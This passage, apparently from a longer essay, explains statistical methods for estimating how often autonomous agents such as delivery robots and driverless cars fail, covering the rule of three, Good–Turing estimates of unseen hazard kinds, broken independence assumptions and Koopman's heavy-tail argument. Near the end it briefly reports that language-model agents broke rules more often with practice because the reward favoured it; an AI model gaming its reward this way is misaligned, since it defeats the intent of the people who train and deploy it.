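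Strigini also thinks that Kalra and Paddock's approach leaves out what engineers know before the driving starts. That knowledge affects how much confidence a clean record justifies. Suppose the delivery robot fails either once in 100,000 deliveries, because it was designed well, or once in 1,000. A record of 3,000 clean deliveries is about 19.5 times as probable at the lower rate as at the higher one. If a careful hazard analysis had already made the team 50% confident in the lower rate, the record raises that confidence to 95%. If the team started at 10%, the record raises it only to 68%.

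### Estimating the chance of a new kind of failure

The rule of three limits how often an agent fails, but not how many kinds of failure are still to come. For that, statisticians use a method that I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed, according to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022), while trying to break the Enigma cipher in the Second World War. The Good–Turing estimate is

chance that the next incident is of a new kind ≈ f₁/n,

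where n is the number of incidents in the log and f₁ is the number of kinds that appear exactly once. If a log of 1,000 incidents has 12 such kinds, the chance that the next incident is of a new kind is about 12/1,000, or 1.2%.

We can see why this works by removing each incident from the log in turn and checking whether the other 999 include another of its kind. In exactly 12 of the 1,000 cases, they do not. If the next incident comes from the same source as the others, its kind should be new to the log about as often.

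*How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) notes that the estimate is slightly biased, because the exact formula needs the expected number of single appearances in a log with one more entry. This bias hardly matters with 1,000 incidents, but chance could easily shift an estimate based on only 12 single appearances by half a percentage point.

The estimate gives the total probability of all unseen kinds of hazard, but not their number or severity. A total of 1.2% could come from 12 kinds that each cause 0.1% of incidents, or from 1,200 kinds that each cause 0.001%. Any of them could be as minor as a spilled drink or as serious as a fall down a stairwell.

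The estimate also depends on what counts as a kind. If the team files every incident under "collision" or "delay", no kind appears only once and the estimate is zero, whereas treating every incident as unique makes it 100%. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) show this effect in *Blind-Spot Mass* with data from wearable motion sensors. When they added sensor tilt and movement intensity to a list of 14 activities, they got 78 distinct states, and a larger share of the data fell into states with few examples.

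Pal and colleagues extend the Good–Turing idea to estimate how much of a system's use falls into states with fewer than a minimum number of examples. With finely divided states and a minimum of five, the estimate was about 95% for both the motion sensors and 275 hospital admissions. However, they calculated these figures from raw frequencies instead of the Good–Turing formula. Raw frequencies give unseen states a probability of zero, so the 95% includes only states that were seen, but rarely. They also propose weighting each state by the harm it could do, which is sensible, but nobody can set the weight for an unknown hazard.

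Waymo's five recalls between December 2025 and November 2026 allow a rough estimate for driving. Two concerned closed lanes, and there was one each for school buses, floods and people who direct traffic. Dividing the three kinds of hazard that appeared only once by the five recalls gives a 60% chance that the next recall concerns a new kind of hazard. Five recalls are far too few for a reliable figure, and Waymo changed its software after each one, which breaks the method's assumptions.

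### When the assumptions fail

Both the rule of three and the Good–Turing estimate assume that each observation is an independent draw from a fixed source. Koopman, Kane and Black point out that this assumption fails for a fleet of cars, because all the cars have the same software defects and many of them meet the same flood, blizzard or Halloween costumes on the same day. Suppose the delivery robot makes 100 clean trips on each of 30 days, and the main danger is the weather tracked in on visitors' shoes. For that danger, the 3,000 trips provide only about 30 independent observations, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of roughly 10% of days instead of 0.1% of trips.

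The source also changes whenever engineers change the agent. A repair can introduce a new fault, so Koopman, Kane and Black argue that a team relying on field testing alone would have to restart its count after every fix. That seems too strict for a small update, which leaves most of the car's behaviour unchanged, and it would make nearly all of Waymo's mileage irrelevant to its current software. But the school bus fault shows that engineers can't assume an update is harmless.

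An added difficulty in reinforcement learning is that further training can change where an agent goes. Suppose the robot's log covers a year of trips along the corridors, and the robot then learns in further training that the kitchen is a quicker route. The Good–Turing estimate from the corridors does not cover kitchen hazards such as hot oil and trailing cables. An old log becomes less useful for predicting what an agent will meet next as training rewards the agent more for finding unusual solutions.

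The failures found by an adaptive tester have a similar problem. The tester seeks out rare situations and learns from each success, so its failures are neither independent nor typical of real use. If 12 of its 1,000 collisions are each the only one of its kind, the resulting 1.2% doesn't apply to the robot's deliveries. Engineers can correct for a known change in frequencies with importance sampling, the weighting described earlier for rare accidents. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applies this method to the search for failures. The correction can't account for situations that the tester had no way to produce.

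### Koopman's heavy tail

Even when the assumptions hold, the number of remaining hazards can make repair hopeless. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, compares two imaginary cars that each meet a dangerous surprise once in a million miles and have each driven a billion test miles:

| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
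| Miles between surprises of one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Kinds met in testing | All, about 10 times each | About 1% |
| Miles between surprises after repairs | Very many, with luck | 1.01 million |

Each car has met about 1,000 surprises, so their failure rates are the same and a team can't distinguish them with the rule of three. It can with the Good–Turing estimate, which is the share of surprises that are the only ones of their kind. The first car's log would have almost no such surprises, so its estimate would be close to zero. The second car's log would have about 990, for an estimate of 99%. A team could therefore use its own log to check whether fixing faults one at a time is likely to work.

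Koopman thinks real roads resemble the second case, in which a "heavy tail" of individually rare events adds up to a substantial risk. The figures are assumptions chosen to make the point, and Koopman's slide has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". The forum post *What's Hard About Long Tails?* goes further and argues that nobody can handle long tails by iterative improvement.

Fixing surprises as they occur helps a lot at first but very little later if a few kinds are common and many more are rare. Suppose a driverless car meets one surprise every million miles, and nine in ten come from 100 common kinds while the rest come from 100,000 rare kinds. After a billion miles, fixing the common kinds would increase the distance between surprises to about 10 million miles. Over the next billion miles, the car would meet about 100 more surprises, nearly all of new kinds, and fixing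 those would barely reduce the rate. The car could be much safer than human drivers on average and still reach this limit.

The argument also assumes that each repair deals with only one kind of surprise. If training on one surprise also protected the car against 49 related kinds, with no overlap, then 1,000 repairs would remove half of the 100,000 kinds and double the distance between surprises. The heaviness of the tail therefore depends on both the world and how well the agent generalizes. Koopman is pessimistic about generalization, noting that retraining sometimes fails to fix even the case it was meant for, and cites a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help train Waymo's cars to stop for buses.

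Koopman also defines an edge case as anything under-represented in training, and says that any mistake a driverless car makes without an equipment defect is an edge case. This makes the need for full coverage true by definition, so no evidence could count against it. Calling every such mistake an edge case also hides other causes, such as the reward. Shen's language-model agents broke rules more often the more they practised because the reward favoured breaking them, and more examples would not have helped.

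Koopman's practical conclusion doesn't depend on that definition. Because the world keeps changing and ordinary things keep combining in new ways, Koopman concludes that engineers need to catch enough edge cases for the remaining risk to be acceptable. For the rest, Koopman relies on remote staff to advise a car when it is unsure. This works only if the car detects that it needs help and the person understands the scene, has time to act and gives the right answer. A power cut or an earthquake could make hundreds of cars request help at once, and a company that plans its staffing as if surprises were independent would then have too few people.
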